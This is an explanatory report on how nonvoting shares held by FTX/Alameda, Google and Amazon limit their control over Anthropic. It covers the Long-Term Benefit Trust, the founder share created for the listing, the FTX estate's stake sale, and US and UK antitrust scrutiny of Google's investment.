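# Nonvoting stakes in Anthropic: FTX/Alameda, Google and Amazon

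## What a nonvoting share gives up, and who controls Anthropic

Anthropic is a San Francisco company that builds large AI models and sells access to them under the name Claude. Seven former OpenAI employees founded it in 2021 with the stated purpose of developing advanced AI responsibly. The work is very expensive, and three of the largest outside funders received nonvoting stock in exchange for their money. Nonvoting shares carry a full claim on a company's value but no vote on directors or other stockholder matters, except where the law requires one.

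FTX, a cryptocurrency exchange, and its sister trading firm Alameda Research bought their shares in 2022, months before both went bankrupt. After Anthropic listed its shares on Nasdaq in November 2026, Google held 13.4% of the company and Amazon held 14.6%. Both sell computing power to Anthropic, and Google's own models compete with Claude. Zinner (2026), in *Anthropic After the IPO*, takes both figures from the final prospectus, which sets out a company's finances and share terms for buyers of newly listed stock.

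Anthropic has responded to the expectation that funders of this size might steer the company by saying that their shares carry no vote. How much this limits their influence depends on what votes decide at Anthropic and who has them.

### What the vote decides

Stockholders elect a corporation's directors, who choose the chief executive and oversee the business. *The Long-Term Benefit Trust*, Anthropic's account of its governance, points out that only stockholders can elect, remove or sue directors, which is why directors ordinarily put stockholders' financial interests first.

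Anthropic is incorporated in Delaware, where stockholders also vote on changes to the charter (the document that creates the classes of shares and sets their powers) and on a merger or sale of the whole company. The directors must approve such a step before the stockholders vote on it. A stockholder with a large block of votes can therefore influence both who becomes a director and whether the directors' proposals pass.

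A nonvoting holder gives up both uses, but its shares gain value just as voting shares do. It can also hold contractual rights that don't depend on its class of stock, for instance over when Anthropic may draw on promised financing. It is still legally a stockholder, so the directors must consider its financial interests, and it can sue them. Because Anthropic is a Delaware public benefit corporation, its directors must balance those interests with the interests of people the company affects and a stated public purpose. Under Delaware law, only stockholders with at least 2% of the shares, or $2 million worth at a listed company if that is less, can sue over that balance. Nonvoting shares count toward the threshold, and Amazon and Google pass it easily.

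Under Delaware's corporation statute, holders of a class of stock get a separate vote on any charter amendment that would worsen the powers, preferences or special rights of that class, even if the charter gives them no voting rights. Anthropic could not, for example, halve the nonvoting shares' claim on profits without the consent of the holders of a majority of those shares.

The Delaware Supreme Court read this exception narrowly in January 2024, when it ruled against holders of nonvoting stock in Snap, the social media company, who wanted a class vote on an amendment that shielded officers from certain lawsuits. The court reasoned that the right to sue belonged to all stockholders and was not a special feature of their class. A merger also triggers no class vote unless the charter provides for one. The exception therefore lets Amazon or Google defend the terms of their own shares, but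 it gives them no say over who sits on the board or which models Anthropic releases.

### Control before the listing

Public benefit status alone has little effect on who controls Anthropic. Brian Israel, then the company's general counsel, told Time magazine in 2024 that it gives the board "a flexibility, not a mandate": stockholders would find it harder to sue directors who put safety ahead of profit, but members of the public cannot sue directors who fail to do so. The status also does not affect who picks the directors.

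Anthropic created the Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees have no financial stake in the company. The Trust elects a majority of Anthropic's board through a special class of stock, Class T. Morley, Berger and Simmerman, who served as Anthropic's outside lawyers, present it in *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (2023) as an attempt to adjust corporate governance so that AI develops safely. Anthropic's board picked the first five trustees, and the trustees have chosen their own successors since then.

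The Trust gained its power in stages. An earlier version, a committee written into the 2021 investment documents, was not due to elect any directors until 2023, and Anthropic announced the Trust's first director, Jay Kreps, only in May 2024. The charter then entitled the Trust to two of five board seats from July 2024 and three from November, with holders of voting stock filling the rest.

Anthropic also built in what it calls a "failsafe", which lets a large enough supermajority of stockholders change the Trust and its powers without the trustees' consent. The company did not at first publish the thresholds, but the blog AI Lab Watch got them in 2024 by ordering the charter from Delaware. Its post, *Anthropic's Certificate of Incorporation*, quotes two ways to make such a change, both of which became harder a year after the Trust gained its right to a board majority.

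| Route to changing the Trust | Until November 2025 | From November 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Three groups, each of which must agree | A majority of the founders' voting common stock, of the Series A preferred stock (from the first big investment round) and of all other voting preferred stock | 75% of the founders' stock, 50% of Series A, 75% of the other voting preferred |
| One count of all voting power | 75% | 85% |

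The amendment also needed approval from three quarters of the board, whichever route was used. On a board of five, that means four directors, so at least two of the three elected by the Trust would have had to agree to weaken it.

The charter restrained the Trust in other ways too. By March 2025, it allowed certain decisions to be made subject to either the consent of the director elected by the preferred stockholders or the approval of 61% of the board. Three directors on a board of five, at 60%, would fall short of that threshold.

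### The general counsel's argument, and the objection to it

Israel had to explain this because OpenAI's board had dismissed its chief executive, Sam Altman, in November 2023 and reinstated him within days under pressure from staff and investors, especially Microsoft. Anthropic's investors and clients wanted to know whether the same could happen there. There was also an opposite concern, that Amazon and Google might use the failsafe to force a change in Anthropic's governance.

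Israel said this would be impossible, according to Time's paraphrase. The two companies owned no voting shares, so they could not elect board members or count toward any supermajority needed to rewrite the Trust's rules. He added that the Series B stock, much of which FTX had originally bought, had no votes either.

The charter bears him out. Both routes in the table expressly leave out "the Non-Voting Preferred Stock".

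Israel's point about the supermajority is correct, but it matters less than it seems to. Amazon and Google each owned less than 15% of Anthropic at the time, according to a person Time described as familiar with the matter. Even with full votes, they would have fallen far short of 75%, let alone 85%. Votes might have given them a veto, since anyone with more than 15% of the voting power can block an 85% majority. Excluding nonvoting stock from the count therefore took away their chance to defend the Trust as well as their chance to attack it. Israel's other point, about electing directors, matters more. With votes on so much preferred stock, the two companies could have strongly influenced the choice of the investors' director.

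AI Lab Watch had raised a different objection, about voting stockholders, before it obtained the charter. *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless* said that stockholders could apparently overrule or abolish the Trust, and that Anthropic had not shown publicly that the Trust could do anything they disliked. A follow-up comment under the charter post tentatively called the thresholds reasonable and asked Anthropic to publish the separate Trust Agreement or let an outsider read it.

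Jesse Fried, a Harvard law professor, thinks the investors' "kill switch" makes Anthropic's arrangement workable, because trustees who can be removed will back off before a fight goes too far. *Anthropic is about to sell a safety mission Wall Street can veto* (Gioino, 2026) reports his argument, which he made in a paper with Idan Reiter. Fried and Reiter argue that guardians of a company's mission whom nobody can remove tend to overreach and then lose what they were guarding. They cite OpenAI's board in 2023 and the ice cream maker Ben & Jerry's. The independent directors of Ben & Jerry's tried to end sales through the company's Israeli licensee, and its parent company, Unilever, then gave that licensee permanent rights.

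Fried and AI Lab Watch largely agree on the facts. They disagree about whether a Trust that has to worry about being removed could still hold back a profitable model it thought dangerous, and nobody has seen that tested. Neither view contradicts Israel, who was talking only about Amazon and Google. His argument shows that those two companies had no control over Anthropic, but it doesn't change the control held by the founders and the voting investors.

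### Control since the listing

The listing changed who holds that power. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the preliminary prospectus it filed on October 26, sets out five classes of common stock.

| Class | Holder | Claim on profits | Vote |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | The public, the founders and other investors | Yes | One per share; together 49.9% of the general vote |
| N | Mainly strategic business partners such as Amazon and Google | Same as Class A | None, except where the law requires one |
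| F (the founder share) | A company of the seven co-founders | No | 50.1% of the general vote |
| T | The Trust | No | Elects and removes a majority of the board |
| E | Employees other than the co-founders | No | Certain limited matters only |

The founder share is new. Anthropic's leaders had never had extra voting power before, according to The Information's *Anthropic Prepares Supervoting Power for Founders as it Readies for Mega-IPO*, which broke the news of the plan in August 2026. The share is also immune to dilution, the fall in a holder's percentage when a company issues new shares to others, so the founders' company keeps its 50.1% however much stock Anthropic sells.

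Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic's dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*, describes two limits on the founder share. If most of the co-founders cannot agree how to vote, its votes are split in the same proportions as the Class A votes. The share disappears if, for 90 days, fewer than three of the seven co-founders remain in the company that holds it.

According to Zinner's account of the final prospectus, the Trust elects four of the seven directors and the general vote elects the other three, so the founders choose those three if they agree. Lichtenberg quotes the filing's warning that holders of Class A stock "generally will not be able to affect the outcome" of any stockholder vote.

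In *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (2026), the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz reads the filing to mean that the founders can still override the Trust if the employees join them. He expects the founders to largely run Anthropic as long as enough of them stay, and the Trust to take over after that.

The cover pages of the prospectus fit Mowshowitz's reading without proving it. They give employees a class of stock whose only function is to vote on "certain limited matters", which they do not list. *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (Popular AI, 2026) describes these matters as specified protections, as one would expect if employees had to consent before anyone rewrote the Trust's powers. If Mowshowitz is right, stockholders can still override the Trust, as the 2024 objection held, but the stockholders who matter are now current and former Anthropic employees. The "Wall Street" veto in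 the headline of Gioino's June article then looks out of date. Amazon's and Google's Class N stock gives them no say in an override under either arrangement.

According to Anthropic's filing, a Class N share generally turns into a Class A share when its holder sells it to an unaffiliated third party. A pension fund that bought Amazon's nonvoting shares, for example, could vote them. This rule suits the purpose of Class N stock if that purpose is to keep particular companies from voting. It also means that issuing nonvoting stock does not permanently reduce the number of votes outsiders can cast.

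### What 28% would have been worth

To see roughly how much the missing votes matter, suppose Amazon's 14.6% and Google's 13.4% carried ordinary votes. For simplicity, assume every share with a claim on profits has one vote and every holder uses it.

Without a founder share, the two companies together would have 28% of the votes (14.6% + 13.4%). By Lichtenberg's figures, the seven co-founders hold about 240 million shares each. Bercea's *Anthropic IPO* puts the total after the listing at 13.22 billion shares, so the founders together would hold roughly 13%, and Amazon alone would outvote them. Many small holders do not vote, which would raise the two companies' share of the votes cast above 28%.

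The founder share carries 50.1% of the vote, so the founders would win even if every other shareholder voted against them. Google and Amazon would have 28% of the remaining 49.9%, or about 14% of the total vote. That 14% would give them no say in electing the four directors whom the Trust chooses.

The nonvoting term currently adds little to what the founder share and the Trust already do. It would matter again if the founders fell out, because the founder share would then copy the Class A result, leaving the decision to Class A holders. If Amazon and Google were among those holders, their 28% would again count in full. The same would happen once too few founders remained and the founder share lapsed, although the Trust would keep its four seats.

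The nonvoting term mattered most in the years before the listing, when there was no founder share and votes followed ordinary stockholdings. From late 2024, the Trust offered some protection because it could fill most of the board. But in 2022, when FTX and Alameda invested, it could not elect any directors, and an investor with several hundred million dollars to spend could have asked for many votes.

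## FTX and Alameda's stake: bought in 2022, sold in bankruptcy in 2024

Sam Bankman-Fried, who founded both FTX and Alameda, put about $500 million into Anthropic in April 2022, most of the company's $580 million Series B round. The investment gave his firms 13.56% of Anthropic, according to Alex Kantrowitz's newsletter Big Technology (2025). At that price the whole company was worth about $3.7 billion ($500 million ÷ 0.1356), slightly more than the $3.4 billion valuation in Axios' *FTX may be able to repay all customers and creditors* (2024).

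April 2022 is the better-supported date for the purchase, though much of the press coverage says 2021 and the court papers disagree. The U.S. Government's *United States v. Samuel Bankman-Fried* (2023), a letter from prosecutors to the judge at his fraud trial, dates the investment to April 2022. His lawyers seem to have given the same month, judging by Blockworks' *SBF defense petitions court to let them bring up Anthropic investment*, and Anthropic announced the Series B at the end of that month. But FTX's bankruptcy lawyers wrote in February 2024 that the firms had invested in 2021, as CryptoPotato reported. The Block gives October 2021, but the coverage doesn't explain where that date comes from.

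The purchase date helps identify the stock. Anthropic's general counsel, Brian Israel, told Time in May 2024 that the company's Series A shares, from 2021, carried votes and its Series B shares did not.

### Amodei's explanation

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, explained on Kantrowitz's podcast in July 2025 why the shares had no votes. In the transcript from The Singju Post (2025), he recalls meeting Bankman-Fried four or five times. A couple of people had told him that Bankman-Fried was "hard to work with" and liked to "move fast and break things", which Amodei thought normal for Silicon Valley. Bankman-Fried was also optimistic about AI and interested in its safety. Amodei therefore decided to take the money, keep him off the board and "give this guy non-voting shares". In his Big Technology profile, Kantrowitz describes the warnings in his own words as "red flags".

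Amodei said this almost three years after FTX collapsed, when anyone in his place would want to have been wary of Bankman-Fried. Nothing published in 2022 seems to record the terms or the reasons for them. Bankman-Fried belonged to the effective altruism movement, which tries to work out how to do the most good. When FTX failed that November, other members of the movement asked one another online who would end up controlling Anthropic. One asked whether a buyer of the stake would get a board seat. Another replied that this depended on Anthropic's governing documents, which did not appear to be public, and that the shares might have no votes.

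The charter in force after the April 2022 round should settle what the terms were. AI Lab Watch obtained past versions of the charter as well as the 2024 version, but *Anthropic's Certificate of Incorporation* quotes only the 2024 version.

Israel's statement supports Amodei's account of the terms but complicates his reason for them, because it covers the whole Series B, including roughly $80 million from other investors. Anthropic may have set the terms with its main buyer in mind, who supplied 86% of the money ($500 million of $580 million). Or it may already have preferred to raise money without giving investors votes, whoever they were.

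Amodei's reason is also narrower than protecting the company's mission. He said Bankman-Fried sounded like "a bad person to deal with every day", which is a good reason not to work with him but doesn't show that Amodei expected him to push Anthropic toward unsafe decisions.

Amodei's account leaves Anthropic open to criticism for taking the money, because he had doubts about Bankman-Fried and still let him supply most of a funding round. Amodei said Anthropic had raised "mere hundreds of millions" three years before the interview, so Bankman-Fried must have provided at least half of that. Prosecutors later said the money came from FTX customers' deposits.

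Amodei replies that the deal "seemed like a sensible thing to do" and that Bankman-Fried's conduct turned out to be far worse than he had imagined. This fairly answers the charge that he should have foreseen the fraud. Venture capital firms such as Sequoia Capital and Paradigm put around $2 billion into FTX itself, as Axios noted, and they missed it too. His reply is less convincing on the risk of depending so heavily on one person, because nonvoting shares protect a company from an investor's interference but not from problems with the source of the investor's money.

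### Dilution during the bankruptcy

FTX and Alameda filed for bankruptcy in November 2022. Control of their Anthropic shares passed to a bankruptcy estate under John Ray III, FTX's new chief executive, who had to sell the firms' assets to repay customers and other creditors. The estate first tried to sell the stake in June 2023 but stopped after potential buyers had spent several months examining it, according to CryptoPotato.

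Anthropic meanwhile raised more money by issuing new shares to others, which reduced the estate's holding from 13.56% to 7.84% by January 2024. PYMNTS reported both figures in *Judge Approves FTX Proposal to Sell Stake in Anthropic*.

FTX and Alameda's stake fell from 13.56% of Anthropic after the 2022 round to 7.84% later. If they held the same number of shares throughout, Anthropic issued roughly 73 new shares for every 100 old ones (13.56 ÷ 7.84 ≈ 1.73).

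The estate still had the same number of shares, and each was worth much more. At the $18 billion valuation reported in the press, its 7.84% stake was worth about $1.4 billion. Axios expected the stake to fetch "well over $2 billion", which seems to leave out dilution, since the 13.56% stake before dilution would have been worth $2.4 billion at that valuation. A solvent investor could have tried to maintain its percentage by buying into the later rounds, but the estate was collecting cash to pay creditors.

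### The sale

At the start of February 2024, the estate asked the bankruptcy court in Delaware for permission to sell the shares at auction or privately. The Block reported that the estate's lawyers blacked out the price they had in mind because publishing it might discourage higher offers. Blockworks' *FTX wants to unload $1.4B Anthropic stake* quotes their request to be able to sell in portions "at different times, and by different means". They planned to time the sales to follow Anthropic's fundraising.

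Some FTX customers objected that Bankman-Fried had bought the shares with money embezzled from them. If so, the proceeds might belong to those customers alone rather than to all of FTX's creditors. They accepted the sale provided they could argue this later, according to crypto.news' *FTX receives go-ahead to sell its stake in AI startup Anthropic*. Coinlive reported that David Adler, a lawyer for some of the creditors, raised their concerns at the February 22 hearing, and that new wording on creditors' rights in the court order addressed those concerns. Judge John Dorsey then approved the sale.

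The estate sold the shares in two batches, both at about $30 a share.

| | First batch | Second batch |
|---|---|---|
| Date of court filing | March 22, 2024 | May 31, 2024 |
| Proceeds | $884 million | $452.2 million |
| Shares, approximately | 29.5 million | 15 million |
| Largest buyer | ATIC: 16,664,167 shares for $500 million | G Squared: 4.5 million shares for $135 million |

The first batch had two dozen buyers, according to Law360's *FTX Reaches Deals For $884M In Ch. 11 AI Biz Stock Sales*. Among them, funds managed by Fidelity bought nearly 1.5 million shares for over $44 million, according to Blockworks' *FTX to sell $884M of Anthropic shares*. The trading firm Jane Street spent nearly $100 million. Another buyer, ATIC, is linked to Mubadala, an Abu Dhabi government investment company, Blockworks also reported. G Squared, a venture capital fund, bought about a third of the second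 batch, according to Bitcoinist, and more than 20 other funds bought shares in that batch, according to BeInCrypto.

Together the two batches raised about $1.34 billion, 2.7 times what Bankman-Fried had paid. About 44.5 million shares, or 7.84% of the company, at $30 each imply a value of $17 billion for Anthropic. That is between the two recent valuations, $15 billion and $18.4 billion, in Bloomberg's *FTX Cash Pile of $6.4 Billion Set to Jump With Sale* (2024). The estate thus seems to have got roughly the market price, even though every buyer knew it had to sell.

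Press reports on the motion and the two sale filings give amounts, prices and buyers but do not mention votes, so they do not show whether the filings described the shares as nonvoting or whether the buyers gained any votes. The best evidence on the buyers is a statement Israel made to Time about two months after the estate filed the first batch of sales. He said that holders of Series B stock had no votes, so ATIC and the other buyers in that batch probably gained none. His statement came too early to cover the second batch, but its buyers presumably got the same stock on the same terms. Anthropic's later Class N shares, by contrast, generally gain a vote when an outsider buys them.

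### What votes would have changed

The estate held its shares from November 2022 until the spring of 2024. The Trust elected its first director only at the end of that period, so a large block of votes would have had more influence then than it would today.

A 13.56% share of the votes would not have been enough to pass or block an ordinary majority decision alone. By 2024 the holding had fallen to 7.84% of the shares. Amazon and Google had no votes and each owned less than 15%, so the remaining stockholders, including the estate, owned more than 70% of the company. If each of those shares had carried one vote, the estate would have had at most about 11% of the votes (7.84 ÷ 70). It would have needed more than 25% to block a change to the Trust under the 75% rule then in force.

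If its shares had carried votes, the estate would have been much stronger in a separate vote of the Series B, where it held about 86% of the stock if all investors paid the same price. Venture capital investors often negotiate a right to approve a sale of the company or the issue of new stock that ranks ahead of theirs. If the Series B had had this right, the estate could have delayed Anthropic's 2023 fundraising until someone offered a good price for the estate's shares. It might also have had a large say in choosing the preferred stockholders' director. Because its stock was nonvoting, it kept only the class vote that Delaware law guarantees.

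Ray's team had no reason to care how Anthropic developed its models. At the February hearing, FTX lawyer Andrew Dietderich compared the sale to "selling everything and putting the money in the bank", according to Coinlive. An owner with that aim would have used votes to raise the price, perhaps by offering the whole block to a company that wanted influence over Anthropic. Without votes, the estate had only a financial claim to sell. It had no other way to pressure Anthropic, since it had no new money to invest and supplied nothing the company needed.

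Bankman-Fried was in a stronger position during the seven months before the collapse, when Anthropic could still hope for more of his money. Keeping him off the board may have mattered more in that period than denying him votes, because directors attend meetings and see confidential plans. It also meant Anthropic had no FTX director to remove when the fraud came out.

Nonvoting terms could not prevent the sale. A private company normally chooses when to take on new investors, but here a court and a bankrupt firm's managers put 7.84% of Anthropic on the market, and a company linked to a foreign government became a stockholder. Anthropic may have had some control over who the buyers were, but through a rule that would work just as well for voting shares. In a notice about investment scams, Anthropic (2026) warned that its bylaws void any stock transfer its board has not approved. If that rule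 already applied in 2024, the board could have tried to turn away a buyer it distrusted, though the bankruptcy court might have limited its power to do so.

The stake also became an issue in Bankman-Fried's fraud trial. Prosecutors asked the judge in a letter to keep its current value from the jury, arguing that misusing customers' deposits was a crime whether or not the investments later made a profit. They added that startup valuations were too speculative to show that customers would get their money back, noting that investors had valued FTX itself at around $32 billion in 2022 and that its shares were by then worth nothing. Bankman-Fried's lawyers opposed the request in their own letter, arguing that the stake's gain was evidence that Alameda invested well, Blockworks reported.

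## Google's stake: what the antitrust filings and the UK merger review showed

Google first invested in Anthropic in late 2022, around the time FTX collapsed. It paid about $300 million for roughly 10% of the company, and the deal required Anthropic to spend the money on Google's cloud computing service, according to the press report *Google invests $300mn in artificial intelligence start-up*. Unlike FTX, which had supplied only cash, Google also supplied computing power, which gave it a way to affect Anthropic's plans independent of its shares.

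For more than two years, the public knew little about the terms of those shares. The details came out through a US court case about internet search and a UK merger review.

### What Anthropic's filings disclosed

The New York Times' *Inside Google's Investment in Anthropic* reported in March 2025 that Google owned 14% of Anthropic and could own no more than 15%. Google had no vote, no board seat and no right to a board observer, who can attend board meetings but not vote. It had invested more than $3 billion. Under a 2023 agreement between the companies, it was due to invest another $750 million that September through a convertible note, a loan that can turn into shares on agreed conditions.

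These figures came from Anthropic's court filings. The public copies had parts blacked out, but after the newspaper argued for more public access to the case, Anthropic's law firm sent it a full version.

A funding round that month valued Anthropic at $61.5 billion. In *The Curious Case of Amazon's Anthropic Stake*, Siegler calculated that Google's 14% was worth $8.61 billion, nearly three times what it had paid. If the $750 million note had converted into shares at the same valuation, Google would have held almost exactly 15% ((8.61 + 0.75) ÷ (61.5 + 0.75)).

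An ownership ceiling is useful even for shares without votes, because Anthropic's directors must consider stockholders' financial interests, and a company that owned 40% would account for a large part of them. But the ceiling limits only ownership, so Anthropic could still rely on Google for much more than 15% of its computing power.

### From a forced sale to no remedy at all

In August 2024, Judge Amit Mehta of the federal court in Washington, D.C., ruled that Google had illegally maintained a monopoly in internet search. Anthropic was not a party to the case. In November 2024, the Justice Department and a group of states proposed a first set of remedies that would have forced Google to sell its stakes in AI companies and barred it from buying new ones. They saw those companies as possible future rivals to Google's search engine, according to the law firm Mintz's *DOJ Scraps Proposal to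 Require Google to Sell AI Investments* (2025).

In February 2025, Anthropic asked to take part in the hearing on remedies. It said the Justice Department's proposal had "blindsided" it, and it described Google as a minority investor with nonvoting shares, no board representation and no exclusive rights to Anthropic's products, according to MLex's *Anthropic 'blindsided' by DOJ remedy proposal in Google case, US court told* (2025). In the filing, quoted in MediaPost's *Anthropic Wants To Weigh In On Google Search Monopoly Fight*, Anthropic warned that a rushed sale could depress its value and make it harder to raise money, and predicted an "unjustified windfall" for bigger competitors, including Google's Gemini. Anthropic co-founder Tom Brown said the company would "suffer grievous harm" if Google had to cut its ties, The New York Times reported.

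Anthropic was thus arguing both that Google had little control over it and that losing Google would badly hurt it. These claims can both be true, because a forced sale of 14% of a private company would probably lower its share price whether or not the shares carried votes. But Anthropic also told the court that it had "committed extensively" to chips made by Google and Amazon. A company that has built its systems around a supplier's chips has a strong reason to stay on good terms with that supplier, even if the supplier holds only nonvoting stock.

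Brown's claim went untested. The Justice Department opposed his written testimony as too late, because the department had raised the possibility of a forced separation the previous October. MediaPost's *DOJ Opposes Anthropic Request To Enter Google Antitrust Battle* reported that the department said it had no time to question him or collect documents before the hearing. Law360's *Anthropic Can't Weigh In On Google Search Fix* reported that Mehta turned down Anthropic's request to give input. Anthropic also had an obvious interest in making the harm sound serious.

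The government had meanwhile dropped its proposal to force a sale. It explained in the U.S. Department of Justice's *Executive Summary of Plaintiffs' Revised Proposed Final Judgment* (2025), filed on March 7, that a ban on such investments might have "unintended consequences in the evolving AI space". It did not base this change on Google's lack of votes, and it still worried that Google could use its "sizable capital" to gain influence over AI companies.

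In place of the sale, the government wanted 30 days' notice before Google bought an interest in an AI company or formed a partnership with one. The Hart-Scott-Rodino Act already requires companies to report many large deals and wait before completing them. In its post-trial brief, the U.S. Department of Justice (2025) called the notice requirement "minimally burdensome" and said it would mainly extend reporting to deals too small for the existing law.

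Anthropic opposed this version too. In May 2025 it told the court that the duty would create a "significant disincentive" for Google to invest in smaller AI companies (Godoy, 2025, *Anthropic says DOJ proposal in Google search case could chill AI investment*). Without Google's money, it argued, only the largest technology companies, including Google, would be able to build the most advanced models. Mehta's findings give this some support, since they include an estimate by OpenAI that Claude had 3% of the US chatbot market in December 2024, against about 85% for ChatGPT. But the argument does not explain why a month's notice would put off a company that was already investing billions.

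The U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia's *Memorandum Opinion* (2025), issued on September 2, rejected the notice requirement. Google had broken the law through exclusive contracts that made its search engine the default on phones and browsers, but the court had found no unlawful acquisition or joint venture, so Mehta thought a duty to report investments did not fit the offence. Google kept its Anthropic shares, with no new duty to report further purchases.

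Both sides have appealed. Google filed its notice in January 2026 (PPC Land, *Google asks appeals court to throw out its entire search monopoly loss*), and the government and the states followed in February (Berg, 2026, *DOJ, AGs Lodge Cross-Appeal Over Google Search Remedies*). The government's main complaint appears to be that Mehta refused to ban Google's payments to companies that distribute its search engine (MLex, 2026, *US DOJ, states argue appeal of Google Search ruling*). The two sides asked for a hearing as early as December 9 (Law360, *DOJ, Google Want DC Circ. 'Priority' For Search Appeal*). A forced sale of the Anthropic stake now looks unlikely, since the government stopped seeking one before the remedies trial.

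### The UK test for influence without votes

The UK's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) examined whether Google could influence Anthropic in practice, a question the American case never reached. It issued its decision on November 19, 2024, one day before the Justice Department filed its first proposal.

The review began after the CMA learned of a side letter between Google and Anthropic, a private agreement alongside the main investment contracts. The CMA discovered the letter in April 2024, while looking into Amazon's partnership with Anthropic. Google and Anthropic had signed the first version in October 2022. It gave Google consultation rights, which allowed it to discuss significant business issues with Anthropic's management and give advice.

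The CMA's *Alphabet Inc.'s partnership with Anthropic PBC* (2024) reports that Google had bought nonvoting shares in several steps and lent money through convertible notes, which could convert only into more nonvoting shares. Google also supplied computing power and sold access to Claude through its cloud platform, both under non-exclusive agreements.

UK law lets the CMA review a deal as a merger only if two businesses have come under common ownership or control. The lowest level of control that counts is material influence, which means the buyer can materially affect how the other company behaves in the market, including its strategic direction and its ability to set and reach commercial goals. The CMA considers votes, board seats, supply contracts and financial dependence together, and it looks at "substance rather than legal form", so an investor with no votes can still have material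 influence.

A deal must also meet a test based on either turnover or share of supply. Anthropic's UK turnover was below the £70 million that the law then required. The CMA did not rule on whether the companies' combined share of supply in the UK met the other test, because it had already decided that Google lacked material influence.

The CMA reached that view by examining the possible sources of influence. Google's shares carried no votes, and Google had no right to a board seat. When the CMA asked about the Long-Term Benefit Trust, Anthropic answered that, as far as it knew, no trustee worked or had ever worked at Google.

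The CMA accepted that consultation rights like Google's could, in principle, help an investor influence a company's commercial policy. It thought these rights were unlikely to do so on their own, because other investors had the same or similar rights and might want different things from Anthropic. It also found no evidence that Anthropic was deferring to Google's interests.

The point about other investors is convincing only where investors disagree. If Google wanted Anthropic to stay out of a market where Gemini competes, for example, other investors would have good reason to object. But investors agree about many things. Most would gain if Anthropic grew faster or released a model sooner, and a right to advise is no weaker when several advisers give the same advice. The choices that matter most for Anthropic's safety mission may well be ones on which investors agree.

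The CMA next considered whether Google's expertise and standing in the industry might have led Anthropic or its other stockholders to give Google's views extra weight. It noted that Amazon had comparable standing and that most of the other stockholders were sophisticated investors or had technical expertise. It found no sign in the companies' internal documents that anyone had given Google's opinions special weight.

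Finally, the CMA considered whether Anthropic depended on Google as a supplier. It recognised that a provider of computing power, distribution or money could gain material influence over an AI developer that depended on it heavily enough. For instance, a lender might threaten to withdraw its loans unless the company changed a policy. Anthropic seemed to have organised itself to avoid depending on any one supplier. Its main cloud provider in 2023 was Amazon, and Anthropic sold Claude through several channels and kept raising money from a range of investors. No contract required Anthropic to get Google's consent for a course of action. The internal documents showed a lot of contact between the two companies, but most of it was technical.

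### What the decision leaves open

The CMA had access to internal documents and could compel answers, so its review is the best outside evidence on how Google and Anthropic dealt with each other. However, at the companies' request, the CMA redacted Google's percentage stake, the sums of money and the share of computing power that Google supplied. It also redacted two of the three rights it lists from the side letter, and one whole item among the possible sources of influence it considered. Readers therefore cannot judge for themselves whether the CMA was right to find these things harmless. The New York Times later reported the percentage, but not the redacted rights.

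Material influence depends on what Google could do, but much of the evidence came from internal documents, which mostly show what it had done by 2024. Such documents reveal little about a supplier's power while both companies want the same thing. The CMA partly addressed this by checking the contracts for veto rights, and it found none. But a contract would not show an unspoken worry about losing a supplier.

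The CMA asked whether Google could steer Anthropic's commercial policy, not its mission. The two overlap a good deal, since holding back a profitable model on safety grounds is also a commercial decision. The finding that Google could not steer commercial policy is therefore some evidence that it could not steer such safety decisions either. But the finding applies only to the partnership "in its current form", and the partnership has since changed.

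### Google's larger role in 2026

In April 2026, Google agreed to invest up to $40 billion in Anthropic, more than ten times what it had put in by March 2025. $30 billion of that depends on Anthropic meeting targets. Google's cloud business also agreed to provide five gigawatts of computing capacity over five years, according to index.vn's *Google invests $40 billion in Anthropic as AI competition intensifies*.

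Google bought $10 billion of shares when Anthropic listed in November. It then held 13.4%, slightly less than the 14% it held in March 2025 and still under the 15% ceiling in the court filings. Unlike the FTX estate, Google kept investing, so its percentage stayed nearly the same.

Google's percentage stake has therefore barely changed since the UK decision, but Google has become a far more important funder. The $30 billion is the part of the funding most likely to affect Anthropic's choices, because Anthropic has to reach targets to receive it and so has a reason to avoid delays that might make it miss them. The effect on safety depends on what the targets measure. A sales target would reward a quick release far more than a target for building data centres would.

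Fixed targets also limit Google's power, because if Anthropic meets them, Google owes the money and cannot withhold it over an unrelated disagreement. Google therefore has less leverage than the lender the CMA described, which threatens to withdraw its loans. Google would have more leverage if it could decide for itself whether Anthropic had met the targets, or if Anthropic missed them and had to ask for the money anyway.

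A new UK review would have to re-examine several facts behind the 2024 decision, especially Anthropic's dependence on Google for money and computing power. Anthropic is also much bigger now, so it might meet the turnover test.

### Merger law as another reason for nonvoting stock

The March 2025 disclosures drew criticism of the deal. TechCrunch's *Google has given Anthropic more funding than previously known, show new filings* said Google's backing raised questions about how independent Anthropic was, even though Google had no voting rights. Thurrott's *Google Quietly Acquired 14 Percent of Anthropic* accused big technology companies of getting around antitrust rules by forming partnerships with AI firms they would otherwise buy. It also said it was "unclear" how Google could make such large deals without disclosing them to regulators.

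Google declined to discuss the terms of its stake with The New York Times, but said it had invested in a number of companies to earn a return and help the market grow. Anthropic declined to comment, but it has argued in court filings that Google's money makes the AI market more competitive.

The Hart-Scott-Rodino Act explains much of Thurrott's puzzle. It generally requires a filing before a company buys *voting* securities worth more than a threshold, which was $126.4 million in 2025. Stock that gives its holder no vote for directors does not count, so a company can buy billions of dollars' worth without filing. A buyer of notes that convert into voting stock can also wait until conversion to file. Google's notes convert into nonvoting stock, so even their conversion would not require a filing. The government can still challenge an unreported deal in court.

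The notice requirement that Mehta rejected would have closed this gap for Google. It would have applied whenever Google sought to "acquire any interest in, or part of," an AI company, with no exception for nonvoting shares. The government presented it mainly as a way to cover small deals, but it would also have covered very large nonvoting ones like Google's investments in Anthropic. This may help explain why Anthropic fought the seemingly mild rule.

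Nonvoting stock therefore has a use unrelated to Anthropic's mission. It spares a large investor a filing and a waiting period, and it gives both companies a good argument if a regulator investigates. Anthropic made that argument to the American court, and in the UK review the lack of votes ruled out the most obvious source of influence. Giving up a board observer also fits this explanation, because an observer would hear a competitor's confidential plans, which would worry an antitrust regulator.

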